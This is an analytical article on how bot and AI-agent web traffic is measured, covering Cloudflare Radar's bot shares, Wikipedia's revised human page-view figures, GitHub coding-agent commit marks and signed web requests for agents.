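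The HTML figure leaves out video streams, most of the data that phone apps exchange with their servers, and every site that doesn't use Cloudflare. Tom's Hardware points out that people spend much of their time online on streaming, apps and endless feeds, which generate few page requests. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, Rynne Whitnah adds that Google serves some pages to readers from its own stored copies, which probably lowers the human count. The bot count also misses some traffic, because some sites now offer AI systems a plain-text version of their pages, and Cloudflare puts plain text in a separate category from HTML.

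For all content types together, the bot share is much lower. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on dated queries to Radar, gives 34.8% for June. The two figures are compatible because a person's browser loads everything on a page, while many bots take only the text. Suppose each HTML request by a bot comes with *b* requests of all kinds, and each one by a human comes with *h*. Then

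57.5 × b / (57.5 × b + 42.5 × h) = 0.348

which gives h / b = 2.5. If bots made four requests per page on average, people would have to make about ten, which is plausible. (In practice, some requests belong to no page at all.) The HTML share is the better guide to who opens pages, and the share of all requests is closer to the number of requests that servers have to answer.

The figure also varies a good deal. Thubron reported in *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* that the bot share was about 56% and had reached 62% within the previous week. In North America, the average for the week to 17 June was 66.6%. Shares for single countries mostly reflect where the servers are, so the high shares in Gibraltar (92.1%) and Singapore (76.4%) are not evidence that people there use more agents than people elsewhere.

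### Whether it was the first time

Cloudflare had published HTML shares for 2025 six months earlier. Belson, in *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*, divided requests among humans, AI bots, other bots and Googlebot, which Google uses both for its search index and for AI training. Non-AI bots began the year with half of all HTML requests, seven percentage points more than humans. On 2 December, humans had 47% and non-AI bots 44%, so humans were ahead of that one group. Adding Googlebot and the AI bots puts automation back in the majority:

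| Date | Humans | Non-AI bots | AI bots and Googlebot | All bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 43% | 50% | 7% | 57% |
| 2 December 2025 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 53% |
| Early June 2026 | 42.5% | – | – | 57.5% |

The bot share that Prince announced as a record was almost the same as the share at the start of 2025. It was lower than the share in early June 2025, when non-AI bots led humans by 25 percentage points. Belson doesn't give the other two shares for those days, but if they were anywhere within their 2025 range, bots made roughly two-thirds of HTML requests.

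A change of method could in principle mean that Cloudflare's claim still holds. Its *Changelog* records two changes to the bot score in the spring of 2025. Version 9 of the machine learning model became the default on 8 May, and from 14 May, requests that its anomaly detector caught received a score of 2, which is firmly in the automated range. These changes came just before the June 2025 peak and may have contributed to it. The figure for the start of 2025 therefore comes from an older model.

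The comparison with December 2025 doesn't have this problem. Cloudflare's *Machine Learning models* lists no numbered version after version 9, and the company didn't announce its move to continuous retraining until 31 August 2026. Other parts of the score may have changed without an announcement, but on the available evidence, the December and June figures are comparable, and bots had the majority in both months. *Cloudflare Radar Special Report* (Weiss, 2026), an unofficial analysis of Radar data, also put the non-human share of HTML requests above 50% in the first quarter.

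Humans may have had a majority for some time in between. From September 2025 onward, their share sometimes exceeded that of non-AI bots, and a lead of more than about nine points would have given them over half. Prince wrote that the crossover date was unclear because the data was "a bit messy". If bots did overtake humans that spring, they were regaining a lead they had already held.

The new filter may explain some of the surprise. Before 20 May, the public chart covered all content, and bots accounted for about 30% of it. FlowingData's *bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) compared Prince's announcement with a bot share of 30% nine months earlier and asked whether 90% would come next. The 30% matches Radar's figure for all requests in the third quarter of 2025, and by June the bot share of all requests had risen by less than five percentage points.

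The claim is even weaker for the wider internet. In *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans*, Wheatley (2026) notes that search crawlers and similar bots overtook people more than a decade ago, but still attributes the whole 57.4% from Radar to "agentic bots".

### How much of the traffic was agentic

AI companies send bots to websites for three main purposes. Training crawlers collect text for building models, search crawlers index pages so that a chatbot can find them later, and user-action bots fetch a page to answer a question someone has just asked. Only the last kind resembles an agent working for a person, and fetching a page requires far less independence than comparing flights and booking one.

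In 2025, AI bots other than Googlebot averaged 4.2% of HTML requests, ranging from 2.4% to 6.4%. Belson found that training accounted for the vast majority of AI crawling. At its peak, training crawling was seven to eight times the volume of search crawling and 32 times that of user-action crawling. User-action crawling grew more than 21-fold between January and early December, but from the smallest volume of the three.

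Agents could still have caused the increase in bots' share after December. If the number of human requests stayed the same, a fall in their share from 47% to 42.5% means that bots added about 11 requests for every 100 total requests in December. AI bots other than Googlebot made only about four of every 100 requests that month, so agents would need to have added more than two and a half times that number to explain the whole increase. That isn't impossible, given how fast user-action crawling grew in 2025, but Prince's chart doesn't separate agents from other bots. Seasonal changes in human traffic may also have affected the shares, because human traffic on Cloudflare was fairly flat until mid-August 2025 and then climbed through the autumn.

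Radar attributes 47.6% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026 to training, 38.9% to mixed purposes, 8.3% to search and 3.7% to user action. These labels are unstable. TechnologyChecker found that Cloudflare had revised its history between two queries, which raised training's share for August from 40.2% to 48.3% and lowered search's by the same amount, although the crawlers' behavior had not changed. It is also easy to mistake what such percentages are a share of. PPC Land reported training crawlers as 50.6% "of the total" straight after the HTML figure, as if they made half of all page requests. Radar put training at 52.3% of AI crawling that month, so PPC Land's number is almost certainly a share of AI crawling too.

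The 3.7% for user action is probably too low. In September, Radar ranked Claude, the bot that fetches pages for users of Anthropic's chatbot, third among bots whose identity Cloudflare had verified, with 5.7% of all requests from those bots. If the 3.7% included Claude's requests, AI crawlers would have made more than 1.5 times as many requests as all verified bots combined. Cloudflare presumably leaves this bot out of the breakdown by purpose or counts it under another purpose.

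Anthropic's share of verified-bot requests rose from below 2.5% in May to 12.7% in June. TechnologyChecker thinks Cloudflare had begun to recognise the fetching bot as Anthropic's, which seems more likely than a real fivefold increase in a month. Bots can also use false names. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare*, reports that the largest "AI crawler" on one website was a program looking for login details under a nonprofit's name.

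Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* provides a comparison from outside Cloudflare, covering more than 5,000 websites that use Known Agents' tracking products. Bots make 35% of visits, and 28% of bot activity is related to AI. Assistants that fetch pages for a user's question make up 3.8% of bot activity, or about 1.3% of all visits. The index has a separate type for agents that operate a real browser to complete complex tasks, but this type isn't in its list of the most active types, which together account for 99.9% of bot activity. These agents therefore make up at most about 0.1% of the bot activity that Known Agents recognises, though it may misclassify others as human visitors.

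Cloudflare has since made agents easier to separate from other bots. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, site owners have been able to set different rules for search, training and "agent" traffic since July 2026. The "agent" category covers both chatbot fetches and agents that use a browser. Releasebot's *Analytics Updates & Release Notes* reports that in November, Radar's directory began to mark whether a bot visits sites under its own identity or on behalf of a person or another agent. Counting HTML requests separately for these two groups would directly test Prince's explanation.

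### From requests to people

An agent can load hundreds of pages for one person, so even an accurate count of agent requests would be a poor measure of how many people use agents. If 100 people view 10 pages each, and ten of them switch to agents that fetch 100 pages each, bots make 53% of requests even though only 10% of people use agents.

The calculation can be run backwards. If agents make a share *B* of requests, and each agent fetches *k* times as many pages as a person would, the share of people who use agents is

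B / (B + k × (1 − B))

Applied to Cloudflare's 57.5%, this gives very different answers for different values of *k*:

| Pages fetched by an agent for each page a person would view | Share of people using agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 6% |
| 100 | 1.3% |

In the IBM article, Sandi Besen estimates that one question to a research agent triggers about 20 searches, so the third row is as reasonable a guess as any. All four rows greatly overestimate actual use because they are based on the assumption that every bot request came from an agent serving someone, when many came from search engines, training crawlers and attackers.

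Bots don't always get to read the pages they request. In the third quarter of 2026, websites answered 37% of crawler requests with a type of error that includes refusals, up from 14% a year earlier. They successfully served 47%, down from 73%. A crawler that is turned away and tries again adds to the bot count each time. Such retries could become more common because, for domains that joined from 15 September, Cloudflare now blocks training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertisements.

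### Why other companies' figures differ

Several other companies publish a bot share, and most of the differences come from what they count and where:

| Publisher | Share | Unit | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | 57.5% bots | Requests for HTML | Sites using Cloudflare |
| Cloudflare, third quarter of 2026 | 35.5% bots | Requests for anything | Sites using Cloudflare |
| Known Agents, 2026 | 35% bots | Visits | Over 5,000 customer sites |
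| Imperva, 2024 data | 51% bots | Application traffic | Sites that Imperva protects |
| 51Degrees, year to May 2026 | 13% AI bots | Sessions | More than 3 billion visits |

Known Agents' 35% is close to Cloudflare's lower figure partly by accident. A visit is more like a page request than a request for an image or a font, so Cloudflare's 57.5% is the more natural comparison. The gap between 35% and 57.5% probably comes from the different websites the two companies cover. Known Agents' figure also includes a bot called Known Agent, apparently the company's own, which makes 5.5% of the bot visits.

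Imperva's 51% comes from its annual *Bad Bot Report* for 2025. TechnologyChecker says Imperva counts traffic to the applications it defends, such as login pages and checkouts, where attackers concentrate. HUMAN Security, which tracks fraud, also reports that bots make up more than half of traffic by some measures. Both companies measure traffic too different from Cloudflare's to show whose detector is better. But Imperva's figure is for 2024, so a large security company had reported a bot majority well before Prince said it had happened for the "first time".

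Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, covers an estimate by the data company 51Degrees. The 13% includes only AI bots, so it doesn't conflict with totals of 35% or 57.5% for all bots. It does seem high next to Cloudflare's 4.2% for 2025. 51Degrees counts sessions rather than requests and includes Microsoft's Bing crawler. Both companies' figures exclude Googlebot, since nobody outside Google can tell whether a given visit is for search or for AI.

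The choice of sites probably matters more. In 51Degrees' data, Amazon's bot accounted for 4.1% of sessions and OpenAI's for only 0.09%. Benjamin suggests OpenAI may already have collected most of the open web by May 2025. But on Cloudflare's network, OpenAI made 9% of verified-bot requests in January 2026, the third-largest share in the table. Cloudflare handles 3 billion requests in about 37 seconds, but size alone doesn't make either sample representative.

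Growth rates cause further confusion. Benjamin gives the increase in AI bot traffic as 62.5%, which is the rise in its *share*, from 8% to 13%. If the rest of the traffic stayed constant, the number of AI bot sessions rose by 72%. A much larger figure, growth of 7,851%, has circulated for traffic from AI agents. It means that the traffic became about 80 times as large, but its size can't be calculated without a starting point. Agent traffic would have reached 0.8% of all traffic if it started at 0.01%, or 7% if it started at 0.1%.

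Cloudflare, Imperva and HUMAN all sell protection against bots, and Known Agents sells tools for tracking and blocking them, so alarming figures are good for their business. Botcrawl, a security site, makes this point about Cloudflare but also argues that the true bot share must be higher than 57.5% because bots that behave like people are counted as human. Such miscounting is a real source of error, and Pope writes that customers can tolerate the occasional missed bot but not the blocking of real visitors, which suggests that Cloudflare tunes its system to miss some bots.

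But the true share isn't necessarily higher, because false alarms inflate the figure and sites outside Cloudflare could have fewer bots. Cloudflare's definition of its two classes doesn't include error rates, so the correction formula has to use assumed ones. If the score catches 80% of bot requests and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, the true share is about 72%. If it catches 95% and wrongly flags 10%, the share is 56%. Even if it caught every bot, it would have to wrongly flag 15% of human requests for the true share to be as low as half. Cloudflare's claim that bots are the majority on its own network is therefore fairly robust, unlike estimates for rare bots on social media, where a small false positive rate can account for the entire count.

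### The trend through 2026

TechnologyChecker's queries give a consistent series for all content types:

| Period | Bot share of all requests |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 30.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 30.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 35.5% |
| September 2026 (provisional) | 36.2% |

The increase of more than five points in a year is large, and it continued after Prince's post, but people still made almost two-thirds of requests in September.

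Some of the latest rise may come from a change in measurement. On 24 September, the bot share jumped from 37.6% to 39.6%, and it was still near 39.7% on 1 October. It rose on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and the mix of devices among bots didn't change. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated, since there is no obvious reason for bot traffic to rise in unrelated countries on the same day. The effect on the quarter is small, because seven days at the higher level add about a third of a percentage point to a three-month average.

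Such jumps will be harder to interpret from now on, because the model behind the bot score now retrains continuously on live traffic. Pope presents this as a way to keep up with attackers, and it should catch new bots sooner. But version numbers no longer show when the model changed, so a rise could come from more bots or from better detection. Cloudflare could separate the two by running an old, fixed version of the model on a sample of current traffic and publishing its results alongside the current model's. It already runs each new version alongside the current one before switching over.

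In August, Cloudflare's finance chief, Thomas Seifert, predicted that bots will generate 1,000 times as much traffic as people, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026). Manic's article gives the timeframe as within five years. Across all content types, there were 0.43 bot requests for every human one in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.55 a year later, an increase of 28%. To reach 1,000 in five years, the ratio would have to grow far faster, about 4.5-fold every year.

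## Wikipedia's revised traffic figures and bots built to look human

When Cloudflare's bot share jumps, outsiders have to guess whether the traffic or the classifier changed. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, faced the same question about its own figures in 2025 and investigated it largely in public. Its staff found that bots had been passing as readers for months, so they improved their filter and recalculated the affected figures. The new figures showed human page views falling by about 8%, where the old ones had shown a rise.

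### A surge of readers from Brazil

The Foundation's statistics separate human page views from bot page views. Some bots identify themselves, and a filter is meant to detect the others by their behavior.

In May 2025, page views counted as human were 9% higher than a year earlier. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rise in May 2025 Reader metrics* (2025), an entry in the Foundation's public task tracker, shows that views from Brazil had risen from 275 million to 1.5 billion. The statistics also showed about 300 million devices in Brazil, more than the country's population. Most of the visits didn't come through a link from another site, and the devices carried no cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sharp spike in unique devices for past month on all projects* (2025), a volunteer asked how a script used by three people could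 have been viewed 10,000 times.

Brazil accounts for most of the global rise. Movement Insights, the Foundation's analytics team, reports an average of 19.4 billion views a month for the year to June 2024, so a 9% increase is about 1.7 billion. Brazil added 1.2 billion.

The old filter mostly checked visitors one at a time, and this traffic was spread across so many apparent visitors that few looked suspicious. Their internet addresses didn't help identify them as bots either. In an earlier surge from Singapore, 99% of the traffic came from cloud computing providers, which few human readers connect through. But on one day in late May, 99% of the traffic from Brazil came from addresses outside cloud providers.

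### The new filter and the recalculation

The engineers solved this by looking at groups of addresses together. A program that follows every link on Wikipedia opens pages that readers rarely visit. When many addresses open such pages at the same time, they probably belong to one network.

In an early test, the new rule removed 3–4% of supposedly human traffic on an ordinary day in April and about 85% on a peak day in May. The 85% can't be a worldwide figure, since worldwide views had risen by only 9%, but it fits Brazil, where about 82% of May's views were above the previous year's level. Even if every view removed on the April day was human, the rule's false positive rate was only about 4% for the traffic tested. Analysts ran further checks for false positives and approved the change in late August, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

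The engineers then applied the new rule to past traffic. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Backfill datasets affected by automated traffic detection issues* records that they recalculated the figures for 21 March to 31 August 2025. They could do this only because the Foundation, which normally deletes raw data after 90 days, had extended that limit when the investigation began. But by the time they reached April's monthly device counts, the data for the first days of April was gone, so they kept the old figure and noted that the method changes between April and May.

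According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation had also held back its May statistics from 12 June, while the investigation was under way. Other publishers of bot counts could do the same by delaying doubtful figures, keeping the data needed to recalculate them, and saying where the method changes.

### How much of the 8% is real

In October 2025, the Foundation reported that human page views had fallen roughly 8% from the same months of 2024, a figure that Pew Research Center repeats. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, the Foundation attributes the drop to people getting Wikipedia's information from chatbots and search summaries without visiting the site.

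The task records don't include a worldwide total for the reclassified views. If the original rise of 9% and the revised fall of 8% described the same month, about 16% of the views first counted as human (17 of every 109) would have been reclassified. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures cover different periods and possibly different sites.

Part of the reported 8% decline could come from the change of filter. The recalculation began in March 2025, so the 8% compares 2025 figures from the new filter with 2024 figures from the old one. If the new filter would also have removed 3–4% of the views in 2024, the like-for-like fall is only 4–5%. The true adjustment is probably smaller than that, because the suspicious traffic from Brazil had been growing since January 2025 and the April test may have caught some of it.

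Other evidence suggests that at least some of the decline is real. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI summaries cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%, though Google disputes the measure. Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, followed 5,000 important articles in eight languages and found 26% fewer views in the year to March 2026 than in 2016–2019. Bot filtering also changed several times over the span of this comparison. In 2016, the Foundation didn't yet separate disguised bots from people, which would inflate the earlier count and exaggerate the fall.

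In its draft 2026–27 plan, the Wikimedia Foundation calls falling page views and growing bot traffic a structural shift and proposes to rely less on visitors from Google.

### Another wave two months later

On 1 November 2025, about two months after the new filter went live, traffic classified as human jumped again. Volunteers who compared languages in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sudden traffic increase on 1 November 2025* saw the jump in Wikipedias written in the Latin alphabet and in only one of the others they checked. It is hard to think of a change in human reading habits that would depend on the alphabet.

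Wikimedia Phabricator's *Inflated user traffic since November 2025* (2025) reports that views from Vietnam rose by about 260%. In a sample from the busiest day, most of the Vietnamese traffic came through an internet provider that scrapers were known to use for residential proxies, which route requests through home connections. The inflation was still visible in January 2026, and volunteers complained that they had no other source for their statistics.

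On 7 April 2026, the engineers added another check, a list of technical signatures linked to the bots. They had also begun preparing to correct the data back to November, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, and had informally agreed to audit the filter periodically. The 8% figure predates this second wave, but anyone who extends the series past October 2025 needs to know whether the later months have been corrected.

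### When the count falls and the bots increase

Without false alarms, the formula for the flagged share is simply

detected share = true share × sensitivity

Suppose the true share of bots doubles in a year while their operators get better at avoiding the detector:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| True share of bots | 5% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 30% |
| Detected share | 4% | 3% |
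| Share counted as human | 96% | 97% |
| Bots among those counted as human | 1% | 7% |

If the true share of bots doubles while detection sensitivity falls to 0.375 of its earlier value, the published share falls by a quarter, since 2 × 0.375 = 0.75. The published share falls whenever sensitivity shrinks by a larger factor than the true share grows.

The same fall from 4% to 3% would also appear if sensitivity had stayed at 80% and the true share had dropped to 3.75%, or if sensitivity had fallen to 60% and the true share had stayed at 5%. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs a separate measure of sensitivity for each year, based on bots identified independently of the detector.

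The Foundation's revision is a partial substitute. Running the old and new filters on the same traffic shows how much more the new one catches, but bots that escape both are still counted as human. In a 2026 essay in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, a former chair of the Foundation's board bets that the real human audience is smaller than the charts show. That may well be right, but the decline is steeper than reported only if the filter missed a larger share of views in 2025 than in 2024.

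Detected and undetected bot traffic can also rise together. In January 2024, daily views counted as human on the Dutch Wiktionary, a dictionary run by the Foundation, nearly doubled overnight. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Undetected automated agents on nl.wiktionary*, an engineer noticed that detected bot traffic had spiked at the same times and concluded that the filter was catching some of the bots but missing most. The same thing happened on 16 November 2025, when the new rule caught the most bot traffic on the day that supposedly human views increased most. A simultaneous rise is a useful warning sign, though a big news event might also attract both people and crawlers.

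### Why detectors stop working

Bot operators usually find out when a detector catches their bots, because the site blocks their requests or suspends their accounts. They can then change whatever they think gave them away. Even if operators never adapt, the bots that survive are the ones the detector misses.

A published detector is easier to evade because operators can train their bots against it in advance, as in the experiment by La Gatta and colleagues. Foundation engineers discussed much of their filter openly but withheld some of the characteristics that identified the Brazilian traffic, and they put code for the 2026 check in a private repository. Secrecy may keep a filter effective for longer, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the resulting figures.

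Twitter spambots became harder to detect over several generations. Early ones often had few followers and posted little but links, so detectors looked for those traits. By 2013, the team behind the yang-2013 dataset had described spammers who had adapted to such detectors and had designed a new detector to catch them. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, which Cresci and others published in 2017, tested how well people and detectors could recognise the next generation, including accounts that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome. These accounts had believable profiles and mixed their promotion with ordinary posts. Human judges recognised about nine in ten of the older spambots but fewer than one in four of the new ones, and in one test the 2013 detector caught fewer than one in five of the new ones. In 2023, Botometer missed almost all of the fox8 accounts.

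### AI browsers look like their users

AI browsers can also be mistaken for human readers, even without imitating them as the bots in Wikipedia's traffic did. These are web browsers with a built-in agent that can open pages, click and type on the user's behalf, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, both released in 2025.

When a chatbot fetches a page from its company's computers, the request comes from that company's IP addresses and often carries the bot's name. An agent in an AI browser can work from the user's computer. Its requests then carry the user's home IP address, cookies and logins, and the browser may identify itself as ordinary Chrome. A server log typically records the time, the page, the IP address and the browser's stated identity, and all of these can be the same whether the person or the agent clicked. A site could look for differences in mouse movements or typing,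 but an ordinary server log doesn't record either.

This became a legal dispute in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet's agent shopped in customers' accounts while presenting itself as a normal Chrome browser. Perplexity answered that an agent acting for a customer should have the same permissions as that customer. Amazon's allegations call for some caution because it has a commercial interest in keeping out other companies' shopping agents. But Perplexity's position also implies that sites shouldn't expect such agents to be labelled.

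Counts from 2026 don't show how common these agents are. Known Agents recorded almost none, which could mean they are rare or that most were counted as people. In October 2025, shortly after Atlas came out, the Foundation's analysts decided to create a separate category for visits that arrive through links from AI chatbots. The category can show where a visit began, but not whether a person or an agent followed the link.

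A small number of such agents could distort a readership figure. If one reader in 100 switches to an agent that opens ten pages for every page the reader would have viewed, total views rise by 9%, the same as the false increase in May 2025. The Foundation's new rule would probably miss this, because it is designed to detect coordinated activity across many addresses.

### Signals that cost more to fake

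An account's history, which Katyal's classifier relied on, is harder for operators to change than a browser's name or the wording of a post. It takes years to build, although operators can buy old accounts.

Coordination is also hard to hide, because an operator often needs many accounts or addresses to do the same job. In one of the 2017 Twitter study's two tests, methods that compared accounts with one another caught more than nine in ten of the spambots that had fooled human judges. The Foundation's new rule works on a similar principle and still caught some of the bots in November.

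A bot's purpose can also reveal it, because a crawler copying the whole encyclopedia has to request obscure pages, however human each request looks. Wikimedia slides from July 2025 attribute 35% of page views and 65% of the most expensive traffic to bots. Servers around the world store popular articles and can deliver them cheaply, while requests for obscure pages more often go to the main data centers.

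These signals slow the decline in sensitivity but don't stop it, as the November wave showed. They also work best against large operations. An agent in one person's browser may not belong to a network or have any reason to request obscure pages. Most Wikipedia readers aren't logged in, so there is no account history to check.

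## Agents that declare themselves: GitHub and signed web requests

Many coding agents identify themselves, so researchers can count them without having to detect them. These agents often leave a mark on what they write on GitHub, a website where programmers store software and develop it together. Some web agents have similarly started signing their requests. Counts based on these marks or signatures contain few false positives, but they miss every agent whose owner has turned them off.

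### Where coding agents leave marks

A programmer saves changes to a project as a commit, with a short message describing them. A pull request is a proposal to merge such changes into the main version. Some agents commit through their own accounts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally adds a line to the commit message that names Claude as co-author. OpenAI's Codex puts "codex/" at the start of the names of its branches, which are separate lines of work on the code. Many projects also contain a file of instructions for agents, such as CLAUDE.md.

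Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, collected 932,791 pull requests by five agents from 116,211 projects. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, instead searched commits and instruction files in more than 180 million code repositories. For the same five agents, the two methods give almost opposite results:

| Agent | Pull requests, to July 2025 | Marked commits, to autumn 2025 |
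|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex's work mostly arrives through pull requests that GitHub condenses into a single commit, which erases the agent's mark. Claude Code mostly commits directly. In the months both datasets cover, the pull request data missed 79% of the projects where commits revealed Claude Code.

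The choice of mark matters just as much within commits. A search for Claude's own account found 28,154 commits, about one-thirtieth of the total Khosravani and Mockus found when they also searched commit messages. Their first search for Replit, another coding tool, used the phrase "Generated by Replit" and matched four commits in the October 2025 data. When they added a second phrase that Replit uses, they found 312,705.

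### How many projects show signs of agents

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for 196 different marks left by 63 agents. It included only projects with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits. A follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), repeated the search and added projects created after late August 2025. The October 2025 figures below come from an earlier paper by the same team, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026).

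| Date of search | Projects | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Existing | 15% | 19% |
| February 2026 | Existing | 22.2% | 28.7% |
| April 2026 | Existing | 26.5% | 32.9% |
| April 2026 | New | 71.8% | 76.1% |

The low estimate counts projects with at least one visible mark, and the high one adds a guess at the number without any.

The figure for new projects probably exaggerates the difference, because a project had to reach 100 commits within about seven months to qualify, and agents make that easier, as Robbes and colleagues acknowledge. The percentages are also a poor guide to GitHub as a whole, where most projects have fewer than 10 stars. Khosravani and Mockus found marked commits in 315,426 projects between December 2025 and April 2026, less than 0.2% of the 180 million repositories they covered. This is compatible with the higher percentages because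 those repositories include copies and abandoned projects.

A project also counts as an adopter after a single marked commit. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,226 established projects, each with at least one pull request by an agent. Claude Code had left marked commits in 74% of them, but the marked commits of all five agents in the study made up only 6% of commits from June 2025 to August 2026. The share was rising fast, with Claude Code's marked commits alone going from 0.3% of the commits tested in the summer of 2025 to 10.8% in August 2026.

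False positives are a minor problem in these counts. Robbes and colleagues checked by hand about 400 each of the flagged files, commits and pull requests. They found eight clear errors among the commits, one among the pull requests and none among the files, and a few more cases were borderline. Khosravani and Mockus found no errors among commits from agents' own accounts. Their other searches were less reliable, partly because some human programmers are named Claude.

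Missed cases are harder to check, because an agent's unmarked commit looks like a person's. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study that examined 6,618 *AIDev* pull requests labelled as human and found agent identifiers in 5% of them. Robbes and colleagues found indirect evidence of missed cases in the size of commits. The typical unmarked commit added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in new ones, and they suspect that agents wrote many of the unmarked commits in new projects. New projects may need more code at a time, but the difference was much smaller for marked commits, which typically added 30 lines in older projects and 42 in new ones.

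### From a floor to an estimate

If every mark is genuine, the share of commits with a mark is a floor. How much higher the true share is depends on the disclosure rate, the share of agent-written commits that carry a mark:

true share = marked share / disclosure rate

If 4% of commits carry a mark and half of agent-written commits are marked, agents wrote 8% of commits. If only a fifth are marked, agents wrote 20%. This calculation is the correction formula for a classifier with 100% specificity, using the disclosure rate as the sensitivity.

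Robbes and colleagues estimated a disclosure rate for projects. In February 2026, 61% of the projects with agent files also had marked commits. If that rate also applied to projects without agent files, the 12,951 that the team had found through commits alone would be 61% of a real total of about 21,200. This assumption produced their high estimate of 28.7%.

Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. They tag the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags. The method works only if being caught once doesn't affect an animal's chance of being caught again. That assumption probably doesn't hold for coding agents, because someone who hides one mark has reason to hide the other.

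The team's figures support this. Of the projects with visible agent files, 65% had marked commits. Of the 2,606 projects that kept their agent files private but named them in a public list of files to leave out, only 44% did. If the 44% applied to all projects without agent files, total adoption would be about 35%. Even that could be too low, since these 2,606 projects had also left a trace.

The 61% can't be used to correct a share of commits. A project in which an agent wrote 1,000 commits and left its mark on one of them counts as fully disclosed, although only 0.1% of those commits disclose the agent.

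A detector that recognised unmarked commits would give a more direct estimate, but the existing ones are too weak. Horikawa and colleagues removed the marks from 2.7 million commits and tested whether detectors could still identify the ones agents had written. The best detector caught half of the agents' commits, and only a third of the commits it flagged had originally been marked as an agent's. It relied mostly on the length of the message and the size of the change. Claude Code's typical message had 73 words, compared with 10 for messages labelled human, so a new default style could make the detector useless. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, one detector caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at the threshold chosen for other agents.

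The labels may also be wrong, because some of the apparent false alarms may be unmarked agent commits. If so, the detector is better than it seems. Checking this would require recent commits that are known to be human. Companies that run coding agents on their own servers could check more easily, by comparing the commits their agents made with the marks that remain in public projects.

### When a default setting changes

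Most people leave default settings alone, so a software update can suddenly change the disclosure rate. Microsoft changed the default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases of its code editor, VS Code. According to TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*, a change in March 2026 reportedly made the editor add the co-author line whether or not the programmer had used Copilot. Programmers complained, and from version 1.119 the editor adds it only if they opt in. In a 3GPP code project, someone asked for a false Copilot credit to be removed in an entry titled *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*.

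Suppose that agents write 10% of commits throughout, and an editor starts marking them by default:

| | Mark off by default | Mark on by default | Mark on, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' true share | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Agent commits with a mark | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Human commits with a mark | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Marked share | 2% | 8% | 12.5% |

In the second column, agent use appears to have quadrupled, although only the setting changed. In the last column, the marked share is no longer a lower bound on agent use, because it includes commits that people wrote themselves. An analyst who tracks marks over time therefore needs a record of each tool's default settings as well as the counts.

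### How an agent signs a web request

Web agents have long been able to declare themselves in the user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or bot, but anyone can copy it. A site can also check whether a request comes from an IP address that the bot's operator has published. That is harder to fake, but many operators rent their addresses from cloud companies, so it can be unclear which operator is using an address. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

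Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that replaces these checks with cryptography. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers at least the name of the site and has an expiry time.
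3. The agent sends the signature with the request, along with the web address of the public key.
4. The site fetches the public key, or uses a copy it has saved, and checks that it matches the signature.

An impostor can copy the agent's name and the address of its key, but can't produce a new valid signature without the private key. Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to send it to the same site again until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and operators can also make a signature valid for only one page.

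A valid signature proves that the signer holds the private key matching the published one. It doesn't prove who operates the agent, who gave it instructions or whether its purpose is benign. A proposed companion format, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), would let operators publish an identity and a purpose, but both would be self-reported. Tracing an agent to a responsible person would require a separate identification system.

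Signed requests would give a more reliable count than user-agent strings, but the count would still be only a lower bound on automated traffic. It wouldn't necessarily be a lower bound on AI agent traffic, because a simple price scraper can sign its requests too. The number of signing addresses is also a poor guide to the number of operators, since one operator can set up fifty addresses or replace an old one.

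Signatures could also help with AI browsers. If the browser signed only the agent's requests, a site could distinguish them from the user's own. But the browser's maker would have to implement this, and Perplexity's position in its dispute with Amazon suggests that some makers won't want to.

### Status and the gatekeeper objection

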